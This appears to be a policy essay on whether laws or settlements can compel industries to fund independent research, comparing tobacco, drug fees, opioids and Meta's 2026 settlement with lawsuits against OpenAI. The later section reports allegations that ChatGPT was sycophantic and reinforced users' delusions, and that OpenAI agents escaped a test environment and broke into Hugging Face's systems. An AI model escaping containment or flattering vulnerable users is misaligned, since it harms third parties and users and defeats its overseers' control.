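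The 2009 law is the best evidence that a bargain can produce compulsory research funding, because the FDA has spent part of the fees on university studies. But it does not show that a bargain can do so without proven harm and lawsuits. The harm had long been proven by then, and *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* attributes Philip Morris's change of tactics in the late 1990s to unprecedented losses in court and worsening public opinion.

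### Drug companies pay for faster reviews

Drug companies accepted user fees in 1992 for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Woodcock and Junod's *PDUFA Lays the Foundation* traces the idea to the 1950s, when federal budget officials began pressing the FDA to charge the companies it regulated. The companies opposed every proposal, and so did the FDA, which argued that its work benefited the public rather than the industry. When the agency finally proposed fees for drug applications in 1985, companies called them a "tax on innovation". They particularly disliked that their money might go toward reducing the federal deficit.

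But the FDA was short of staff, and a disorganized application could take six or seven years to get through review. The companies' trade association had a new president, Gerald Mossinghoff, who had come from the Patent Office, which paid for itself entirely out of application fees. He helped broker a deal in which the association would support fees on four conditions:

1. The fees would add to the money Congress gave the FDA instead of replacing it.
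2. They would pay only for reviewing drugs and biological products, such as vaccines.
3. They would be reasonable.
4. The FDA and Congress would make a long-term commitment to improving the review process.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act followed in October 1992. The law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara's memo *Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (1992) projected that the fees would raise $300 million to $330 million over five years and pay for 600 new employees. In exchange for the companies' fees, the FDA agreed to approve or reject the most important new drugs within six months and others within twelve. According to the Pink Sheet's *FDA User Fee Legislation Set for Senate Labor & Human Resources Hearing*, the agency's first target, for fiscal year 1994, was to review 55 percent of applications within twelve months, and the target rose in steps to 100 percent.

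Woodcock and Junod explain that a drug company saved more than the fee if the FDA approved its drug even one month sooner. Congress has renewed the program six times since, according to BIO (2026), a biotechnology trade association.

This money paid the FDA to review the companies' own products. It did not pay for independent research, which the companies' second condition would have ruled out. The 1992 law is therefore good evidence that an industry will accept a compulsory charge when nobody is suing it over the matter, but it is no evidence that it would accept a research levy in that situation. Drug companies profited directly from faster reviews, and they would have had much less to gain from outside scientists looking for dangers in their drugs.

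Lawmakers could try to combine the two by adding a research share to a fee that companies want to pay for another reason. The companies would probably resist, as the drug makers did, but they might accept a small share if the rest of the deal were valuable enough.

### The cigarette makers' own research committee

Cigarette makers started paying for research in 1954, long before anyone forced them to. Studies and a widely read magazine article had linked smoking to lung cancer, and sales were falling. The companies responded by publishing "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with people working to protect the public's health. They also created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Its stated purpose was to fund independent scientists studying tobacco and health.

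The council had a scientific advisory board with distinguished members, but lawyers usually made the final decisions on grants, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which relies on earlier histories of the industry. The lawyers turned down any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive, and looked for projects that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. Some of the research was good science, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco.

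The grants let the companies present themselves as responsible and the science as unfinished, even when the results had nothing to do with smoking. In 1986, 22 years after the Surgeon General's committee reported, the council announced that it had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers, and that eminent scientists considered the questions about smoking and health unresolved. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received the council's grants.

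The failed 1997 deal would have given the companies 90 days to dissolve the council. Minnesota's settlement and then the Master Settlement Agreement also required them to close it.

Critics of industry funding conclude that early funding is independent only if someone compels the companies to pay it. Abdalla and Abdalla see a similar danger in technology companies' funding of research on AI ethics. They argue that dependence on a company's money can distort research whatever the company intended. They don't claim that the companies have a secret plan, because nobody has internal documents that would prove one.

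The reply is that whether companies must pay and whether the research is independent of them are separate choices. A law can make companies pay and still give them influence over the science. In 1968, for example, the government's National Cancer Institute set up a Tobacco Working Group that included industry representatives. A federal judge found in 2006 that the companies had used their seats to try to neutralize the group's animal tests of how harmful cigarettes were. The 2009 law still gave tobacco manufacturers and growers three nonvoting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. A voluntary donor, however, could permanently give a large sum to a foundation it does not control.

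The reply is correct, but few companies are likely to give money away like that. Compulsion keeps a company from ending its payments, but only rules about who chooses the research can keep it from rejecting unwelcome proposals, as the cigarette makers' lawyers did.

### What the government can withhold or impose

A bargain also depends on what happens if the company says no. Suppose that a charge would cost a company *C* and that the deal would bring it benefits worth *B*. If the company refuses, there is a probability *p* that the government imposes something worse, at a cost of *T*. A company that cares only about the expected cost should accept if

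*C* − *B* < *p* × *T*

If the government has nothing to offer and cannot impose anything, the right side of the inequality and *B* are both zero, so the company should refuse any charge.

A 1994 tax proposal shows how a threat can lead companies to accept a payment without getting a benefit in return. The Clinton administration proposed a tobacco tax of $2 a pack to help pay for health care reform, and the industry opposed any increase. By that summer, internal documents showed the industry accepting a compromise of 45 cents, phased in over five years, according to *Impact of tobacco industry and other corporations*. If the alternative was either a $2 tax or none, 45 cents was cheaper on average as long as the chance of the $2 tax was above 0.45 ÷ 2, or about 23 percent. The real choice was more complicated, and accepting the compromise ended up costing the industry little because the health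 care bill never passed.

In 1998 the Senate made the mistake of raising what the companies would pay and removing what they would get in return, so Congress had to pass the bill over their opposition. The companies spent $40 million on advertising against it, less than 0.01 percent of the bill's $516 billion cost. The state lawsuits were a more credible threat, because they would go to trial whether or not Congress acted, and the companies went back to negotiating with the states.

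The FDA had a different kind of power over drug companies, which cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the agency approves it. Each month of delay cost the companies money, though nobody had designed slow reviews as a threat.

Philip Morris's support for regulation is harder to explain as a response to a threat. When the company endorsed regulation in 2001, the Supreme Court had just taken away the FDA's power over cigarettes, so the agency posed little immediate threat. The company may have worried about future lawsuits or a harsher law, but it also wanted rules that only Congress could write. Withholding a benefit can therefore be enough to win a company's support for regulation, if the company wants the benefit badly and cannot get it elsewhere.

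For AI companies, that benefit might be a single federal law in place of many state ones. If Congress permanently protected companies from state laws, it would have little left to offer when they later lobbied to repeal the levy. The drug fees avoid this problem because the law authorizing them expires every five years. But each renewal also lets the companies ask for better terms, so a research program funded this way would have to survive a new negotiation each time.

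## Whether the past cases show a precondition

Nine of the historical cases led to compelled funding of research that was at least partly independent. At least one of these nine falls in each of the table's four cells, which sort cases by whether the harm was proven and whether serious lawsuits were pending.

| | Serious lawsuits pending | No serious lawsuits pending |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm proven** | Flight attendants' settlement, 1997 (partly proven); Master Settlement Agreement, 1998; FDA tobacco fees, 2009 | Kentucky cigarette tax, 1970; California cigarette tax, 1988; British gambling levy, 2025 (largely accepted) |
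| **Harm not proven** | DuPont's C8 panel, 2004 | New York power line order, 1978; French phone mast charge, 2011 |

The past cases exclude the 1992 drug application fees because those fees funded no independent research. They also exclude the phone industry's program and the cigarette makers' own committee because the companies paid for those voluntarily.

The bottom row contains three cases without proven harm, and the right-hand column contains five without serious lawsuits, so neither condition is necessary. The weakest version of the argument requires only one of the two, so only the New York and French cases, which met neither, contradict it.

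Some of these placements are disputable. Cigarette makers were already defending lawsuits in 1988, for example, so perhaps California belongs on the left. But the claim that lawsuits are necessary holds only if all five cases belong there, and the case for moving Kentucky's tax and Britain's levy is much weaker.

The weakest version is harder to refute, because both cases against it have a flaw. New York's utility belonged to the state and wanted a permit, and some French residents had taken mobile operators to court. If a skeptical reader gives each case only a 70 percent chance of being a sound counterexample, and the two flaws are unrelated, the chance that both cases fail is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. And if the French case is dismissed because a few residents' suits count as serious liability, then most large industries face serious liability all the time, and the rule no longer gives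 anyone a reason to wait.

### Are the exceptions too minor?

A defender of the precondition could concede that it has exceptions but argue that they are weak evidence about a serious levy. On this view, an exception should count only if it resembles the tobacco settlement in how much it raised for research, how independent the research was, and how hard the industry fought it.

| Case | Money for research | Who chose the research |
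|---|---|---|
| Flight attendants, 1997 | $300 million, once | A foundation led by the plaintiffs' lawyer |
| California, 1988 | About $30 million a year (forecast) | A state grant program |
| Britain, 2025 | £22.1 million in 2025–26 | Mostly a public research funder |
| Master Settlement Agreement, 1998 | A share of $25 million a year for ten years | A foundation independent of the companies |
| Kentucky, 1970 | About $3 million a year at 2007 sales | A state fund |
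| DuPont, 2004 | More than $20 million over seven years | Three scientists whom both sides accepted |
| France, 2011 | Up to €2 million a year | A national health agency |
| New York, 1978 | About $1 million a year for five years | A state program, with disputed influence from utilities |

(The FDA has spent only part of its tobacco fees on research, so the fees don't fit neatly into this comparison.)

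California's tax passes all three tests, because it was large by these standards, a state program awarded the grants, and the cigarette companies campaigned hard against it. Smokers pay much of a cigarette tax, but they helped pay for the 1998 settlement too. It tied the companies' payments to future sales, and the companies raised prices to make up the difference, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) points out. If California's tax doesn't count as industry money for this reason, neither does the settlement, which is the tobacco argument's main example.

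DuPont's panel is a reasonable counterexample to the claim that compelled funding only follows proven harm. The sum was modest, but a narrow question can cost little to study. DuPont had also fought the residents in court for three years, and the panel's scientists had more independence than most.

The New York and French charges resemble tobacco much less, mainly because they were small. Two small charges can't establish an upper limit on size, but these cases offer no clear precedent for a large AI levy before there is proof of harm or serious liability.

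### Why one case can look like a rule

The tobacco case is well known partly because it ended in court. Trials produce witnesses, secret memos and headlines, while few people outside Kentucky have reason to know about the state's half-cent tax from 1970. People who reason from well-known cases are therefore choosing from industries whose wrongdoing was exposed.

Well-known cases can mislead us about how often lawsuits come first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments have made 100 industries pay for research, 90 without lawsuits and 10 after them. If a case without a lawsuit has a 2 percent chance of becoming well known and a case with one has an 80 percent chance, we would expect to hear of about 1.8 cases without lawsuits and 8 with them. Lawsuits would then precede about 82 percent of the well-known payments but only 10 percent of all payments.

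The nine cases in the table are not a random sample either. Anyone who searches for exceptions will tend to find them, so the split of five cases without serious lawsuits and four with them is not evidence of which is more common. The five cases show only that compelled funding can happen without serious lawsuits.

The argument also requires that the lawsuits caused the payment, not just that they came earlier. Harm could have caused both, because the illnesses that make people sue also worry legislators. The state suits clearly caused the payments to the states, but they account for much less of the decision to fund research, which the attorneys general chose to ask for. Kentucky and California also taxed cigarettes for research before any state sued, so the first step of the tobacco argument is wrong even about tobacco, unless it excludes state taxes.

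### Sudden events and prepared proposals

Political scientists have a different explanation for why governments act after long delays. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transportation policy in the late 1970s, along with 23 case studies. He concluded that three things develop mostly independently:

- Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a crisis or a new statistic.
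- Specialists draft and revise proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested.
- The politics change, through an election or a shift in the public mood.

A law becomes likely when the three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. These windows close quickly, so the people who succeed usually have a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has just caught officials' attention.

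Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found a similar pattern in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They tracked news coverage and congressional hearings over several decades on issues including nuclear power, pesticides and smoking. Policy tended to stay nearly the same for long periods and then change abruptly when new groups and institutions took up the issue. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that disasters change the policy agenda more when organized groups are ready to use them.

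The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill illustrates the theory well. In 1986 Congress created a trust fund to pay for oil spills but did not activate the tax that would fill it. After the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Congress activated a tax of five cents a barrel, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 allowed some of the fund to pay for research on spills. The harm was obvious and Exxon faced many lawsuits, so the case is consistent with the claim that harm and lawsuits must come first. But the tax fell on the whole industry, and Congress could act quickly because it had already designed the fund.

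On this account, the state tobacco suits and the leaked documents were one kind of event that can open a window, as an election, an accident or a frightening news story might. Several of the other cases fit this account. California's health groups adapted a bill that had died in committee a year earlier. The 2009 tobacco law reused language from a failed 1998 bill and passed after an election changed who controlled the White House. In Britain, ministers had the power to impose a gambling levy for about twenty years before they used it.

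New York's order fits less well, because it came out of a long permit hearing rather than a sudden event. The theory is also easier to apply after a law has passed than before, because something newsworthy precedes almost every law and an analyst can call that event the window. So Kingdon's account is better at explaining why a ready proposal helps than at predicting when a levy will pass. It conflicts with the tobacco argument mainly over whether advocates should draft a levy while they wait.

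### Meta pays the states

Even if lawsuits are not necessary for research funding, serious enough lawsuits might reliably produce it. The largest recent test is the August 2026 settlement between US states and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

State attorneys general announced a joint investigation of Instagram in 2021 and sued Meta in October 2023, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). They alleged that Meta had designed its apps to make young people use them compulsively, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 in violation of federal privacy law. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Meta's attempt to end the case before trial, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported.

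The trial opened in Oakland on August 18 with claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, testified that the company's internal studies had found harmful experiences among teenagers at higher rates than it admitted publicly. Lawyers also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about a feature that encouraged teenagers to take a break. At one point only 1.8 percent of them used it, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General* (2026). (The center is a law firm that represents families suing Meta.)

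The trial was supposed to last into October, but the two sides settled on August 26. The judge approved the agreement that day, the Daily Journal reported. The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed to limit teenagers to two hours a day on its apps by default and to lock them out between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent loosens the settings.

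Official science had not established the harm as it had for cigarettes. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population, though it thought some young people could be harmed. PPC Land's *Meta's teen settlement borrows tobacco's structure and tobacco's flaws* (2026) describes the evidence as correlational and contested. The case therefore supports the view that liability pressure can extract a lot of money without proof of harm.

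How much money depends partly on Meta's competitors. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) adds up the payments listed in the agreement:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed installments of about $1.166 billion | $11.66 billion |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $0.08 billion |
| Separate claims over Facebook data shared with Cambridge Analytica and others | $0.46 billion |
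| **Guaranteed total** | **$12.19 billion** |
| Ten further installments of about $0.502 billion, dependent on rivals | $5.02 billion |
| **Maximum** | **$17.21 billion** |

A state receives its share of the last $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent limits on teenagers' use, and any of them with annual profits above $10 billion also owe comparable sums. If this doesn't happen within ten years, Meta keeps the money. The judge doubted that the condition would be met, since the three companies were not parties to the case. The states replied that they were already suing those companies or pursuing laws that could have the same effect.

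In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. A month later TikTok made a similar arrangement with Alabama, agreeing to pay $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. Like Philip Morris in 2009, TikTok accepted a burden that could also fall on its rivals.

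### What the settlement gives researchers

The agreement lists ways the states may spend the money, including crisis hotlines, after-school programs, digital literacy counselors, phone-free schools, training for doctors, and grants to school districts. PPC Land's account of the list does not mention research. Because the uses are optional, listing research would not have reserved any money for it. The only fixed allocation PPC Land found is in California, where $50 million from each of the first two payments goes to grants and consumer relief at the attorney general's discretion.

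States can still choose to fund research. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says that much of the state's $1.5 billion or more is earmarked for preventing or remedying harm to young people from social media, and that the legislature and governor will decide the details. A study of which remedies work could plausibly qualify. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026) lists services, education and training, with part of the money going to the state's general fund. *Meta settlement brings questions about where and how to use the money* (Hall, 2026) reports that Pennsylvania's attorney general may use the state's share for "any lawful purpose". Wyoming's share will probably go into the general fund, a governor's spokeswoman told WyoFile.

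Meta did announce an independent foundation for social media research, which would receive data from users who consent. PPC Land found no mention of it in the agreement or the court's judgment. If Meta creates the foundation, its support will be voluntary, and the states will have no power under the settlement to make Meta continue it.

The closest thing to compelled research is an audit. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must jointly choose an outside auditor, and Meta must pay the auditor's reasonable costs. The auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and systems, and can talk to employees, which is better access than most university researchers have ever had. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, add that Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but other recommendations are not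 binding.

But the auditor's job is to check whether Meta has made the required changes and how well they work, not to investigate whether Instagram makes teenagers ill. Meta sees each report in draft, and the public gets only a summary without confidential material. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so the public probably won't see the data. The settlement therefore does not pay for independent research of the kind a levy is meant to fund, because a contract fixes the questions and Meta helps choose who answers them.

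### Was it a tobacco moment?

Many commentators called the settlement social media's "Big Tobacco moment". The comparison is fair in terms of size. Leah Plunkett, interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026), called it true "in a descriptive way", because only the tobacco settlements of the 1990s had brought states more money in a consumer protection case. James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media thought the deal proved that the threat of large payments works. But he also credited pending legislation in California, so even he did not attribute the result to lawsuits alone.

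Critics reject the comparison with tobacco for different reasons. Shahid (2026) argues in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* that cigarettes are a poor analogy for algorithms that learn from users' data and change constantly, and that the settlement does not restrict targeted advertising. Prof G Media's *Little Tobacco Moment* observes that Meta's shares rose 1 percent on the news. Meta is worth $1.4 trillion, so the rise added $14 billion, more than the guaranteed payments. A one-day move of 1 percent can have many causes, but investors clearly did not think the settlement was a disaster. The guaranteed installments come to less than half a percent of Meta's annual advertising revenue, by PPC Land's estimate, while tobacco's payments took more than 10 percent of US cigarette revenue.

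Others accept the comparison and see it as bad news. Shelley Marshall, a law professor quoted in RMIT University's *Why Meta's settlement is a commercial win for the social media giant*, thinks Meta copied the cigarette makers' strategy of settling to protect their core business. Matthew Lawrence of Emory University told Hendrix that the deal could be a "Trojan horse" that moves the country toward industry self-regulation.

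Meta's settlement did less for research funding than tobacco's 1998 agreement, which at least created a foundation with a duty to support some research. Tobacco litigation also gave researchers an archive of the companies' internal documents, which may have been worth more than the money. The archive now holds 90 million pages and has supported thousands of peer-reviewed articles, according to St. Claire, Kintopf and colleagues (2019). The audit summaries are a poor substitute for such an archive.

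### How states spent tobacco and opioid money

St. Claire and colleagues calculate that states received $157.6 billion from tobacco settlements over about twenty years. By 2019, less than 3 percent of the money was going toward reducing tobacco use, and only part of that was for research. Legislatures used much of the rest to fill budget gaps. Dennis Scanlon, a health policy researcher at Penn State, told Hall that some of it went to sprinklers for golf courses and subsidies for tobacco farmers.

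Putting the money in a special fund did not always protect it. Ohio put $235 million into an endowment for tobacco control in 2000, but the governor and legislature later moved nearly all of it to a jobs program. Minnesota did better by giving $202 million, about 3 percent of its settlement, to ClearWay Minnesota, a nonprofit outside state government whose work included funding research. A Minnesota attorney general still sued to take ClearWay's money away. St. Claire and colleagues recommend this model for other settlements, though most of them worked for ClearWay.

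Lawyers who negotiated the opioid settlements tried to learn from tobacco. More than 3,000 cities, counties and tribes had sued companies that made or sold opioid painkillers, and state and local governments won more than $50 billion. The harm was proven, and the lawsuits were as serious as any since tobacco. The agreements restricted most of the money to addressing the opioid crisis, but the national settlements of 2021 listed research among many permitted uses and reserved no share for it. Governments interpreted the permitted uses broadly. In 2024 they spent $61 million of the money on law enforcement, including cameras that read license plates, according to an investigation that Hall cites.

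Oklahoma is an exception. In 2019 the state settled with Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, for $270 million. Close to $200 million went to a center for addiction treatment and research at Oklahoma State University. Oklahoma's suit alleged much the same wrongdoing as other states' suits, so the difference came mainly from what its attorney general wanted. Similarly, the flight attendants' settlement funded medical research mainly because their lawyers insisted on it. Proven harm and lawsuits give plaintiffs bargaining power, but researchers benefit only if somebody uses that power to demand research funding.

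### Reserving a share for researchers

In June 2026, eleven weeks before Meta settled, the Federation of American Scientists published Gaurav Laroia and Charlotte Slaiman's *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026). It proposes that attorneys general and judges direct money from technology settlements into "digital resilience funds", which would pay for consumer education, digital literacy, independent researchers, or better enforcement.

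Laroia and Slaiman argue that even a record fine does little to help the public defend itself when the money goes into a general treasury. Their main example of a wasted opportunity is the $5 billion that Facebook agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 over privacy violations. Facebook's share price rose after the announcement, and within a few years the commission was trying to reopen the case over new alleged violations.

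The proposal would not need a new tax, and attorneys general could try it in the next settlement. But researchers would compete with three other uses, including schools and enforcement agencies that are better at lobbying. A fund inside state government could also end up like Ohio's, so an outside body like ClearWay would be safer.

The proposal came too late to have much chance of influencing the Meta agreement, which the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years. Any research money from that settlement now depends on separate decisions in dozens of states, and it may be hard to find out what they decide. *States must publicly track and show how they spend Meta’s settlement money* (Sill, 2026) called in September for each state to publish its spending.

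## Whether AI harm and AI lawsuits are already comparable

Even if governments compelled research funding only after proven harm and serious lawsuits, AI companies might still have to pay, because they may already meet that condition. Between June and November 2026, eleven US states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a faster start than the states made against cigarette companies. The scientific evidence is much less advanced than the lawsuits. No published study seems to link chatbots to deaths the way Doll and Hill linked cigarettes to lung cancer in 1950, and no official scientific body seems to have accepted such a link. Most of the lawsuits also concern chatbots' effects on vulnerable users, while many supporters of a levy worry more about disasters that have not happened.

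### Deaths and delusions

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) reports that they claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defect even if it was careful. OpenAI replied that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused his death. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

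Two other suits concern delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and their estates are suing OpenAI separately. His estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, he had computer chips in his brain, and his mother was trying to kill him, Courthouse News reported. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause his estate's case while his mother's went ahead in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused any harm.

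In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases before one judge in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). They concern GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. AI Productivity reported that the plaintiffs say OpenAI released it despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning it agreed with users even when this put them in danger. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, thought the litigation could last for years. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 suits on December 1.

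The Lebanese father in that headline, Charbel Habib, blames ChatGPT for the suicide of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. He thinks the chatbot persuaded Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

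Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for what it helped users do. A woman sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

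All of these are allegations, and no plaintiff seems to have won a verdict against OpenAI over a death. Megan Garcia of Florida sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI for negligence and product liability in 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. Character.AI agreed to settle several such suits in January 2026, so no jury decided whether its product had caused the deaths. In October it announced that it was bankrupt, Futurism reported.

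These families have done better than the smokers who sued. Cigarette makers faced 808 suits in thirty years without paying a plaintiff, while Character.AI settled about 15 months after Garcia sued. Alina Maria Stan of The Next Web reports that courts have also refused to let chatbot makers rely on Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. And juries may be slower to blame a child for trusting a chatbot than they were to blame an adult for smoking. OpenAI's best defense is therefore probably to argue that its chatbot didn't cause the harm, as it did in its reply to the Raines.

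### What researchers have measured

Better evidence about causation would have to come from studies of many users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, reports one of the largest experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text or one of two voices, and to have a particular type of conversation. Over four weeks, the participants sent more than 300,000 messages. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more, and socialize less with other people.

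This finding does not show that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers did not assign how long anyone spent with the chatbot, so lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so the results also don't show whether they would have been better off without one.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures don't measure how many of these people were in distress because of ChatGPT.

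The number of users also makes it hard to learn much from individual deaths. Suppose that 50 million people use a chatbot, and that 14 in every 100,000 would die by suicide in a year without it, which is close to the US rate. That is 7,000 deaths, and many of the families could later find troubling conversations. If the chatbot raised everyone's risk by 1 percent, it would cause another 70 deaths. A total of 7,000 typically varies by about √7,000, or 84, by chance, so nobody could detect those 70 by counting deaths.

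Smoking was easier to study than chatbots are because it multiplied men's risk of lung cancer by about 14. If chatbots had anything like that effect on suicide, national death statistics would probably show it. Chatbots could still have a large effect on a few people, such as those already prone to delusions, even if their average effect is small. The lawsuits are mostly about such people.

A version of Doll and Hill's study could look for that effect by comparing the chat histories of people who died with those of similar users who did not. The study would need records that the companies hold. Until somebody can do it, the lack of proof reflects the lack of research as much as the level of risk.

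### States have sued sooner

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The suit also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI and Altman ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company while marketing ChatGPT to children. The state's criminal investigation into the Florida State gunman's conversations with the chatbot is ongoing, according to the Florida Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

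Florida is seeking damages, the company's gains, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The total penalty depends heavily on whether a court counts violations by misleading statement or by person who relied on one. At the maximum rate, 100,000 violations would bring $1 billion in penalties.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints have long passages in common. They mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas brought a similar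 consumer protection suit later that month.

OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the incidents in the suits might all date from before that release. Common Sense Media tested the new version and said some of the protections did not work as intended.

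Consumer protection law is useful to states with thin scientific evidence, because they have to show that the company misled people about safety, which is easier than showing that its product makes people ill. In August, Meta agreed to pay states up to $17.2 billion over such claims, although the science on social media's effects was still contested.

California's suit, filed on November 16, concerns people who may never have used ChatGPT. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta writes in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face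 reported it. He also writes that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, which is a harm to the community at large. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack itself, so nobody disputes that it happened. Bonta still has to prove that the company misled people or created a public nuisance.

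An OpenAI spokesman told Boone that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint, but it is also a good reason to charge the whole industry for research on the problem.

The federal government has gone less far. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, another frontier developer, over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The commission is using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could impose significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, according to Axios. The commission has not accused either company in court.

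| | Tobacco | AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **First official acceptance of serious harm** | 1957 | None known |
| **First state lawsuit** | May 1994 | June 2026 |
| **States suing by the end of that year** | 3 | 11 so far |
| **Companies the states sued** | All the large cigarette makers | OpenAI |
| **Main claim** | Repay the cost of treating smokers | Stop misleading and endangering the public, and pay penalties |

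The state suits are recent, and none seems to have reached a ruling on whether OpenAI broke the law. They still look serious, in that their expected cost is large enough to affect what a company does. AI in 2026 therefore resembles DuPont in 2004 more than tobacco in 1998, because there are serious lawsuits but the harm is unproven. The lack of proof is a good reason to tell OpenAI's critics to wait only if one thinks a levy requires proof of harm as well as serious lawsuits.

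OpenAI is only one company, though. If a levy requires liability pressure on every company that would pay it, the other frontier developers do not yet face enough.

### Companies that publish evidence against themselves

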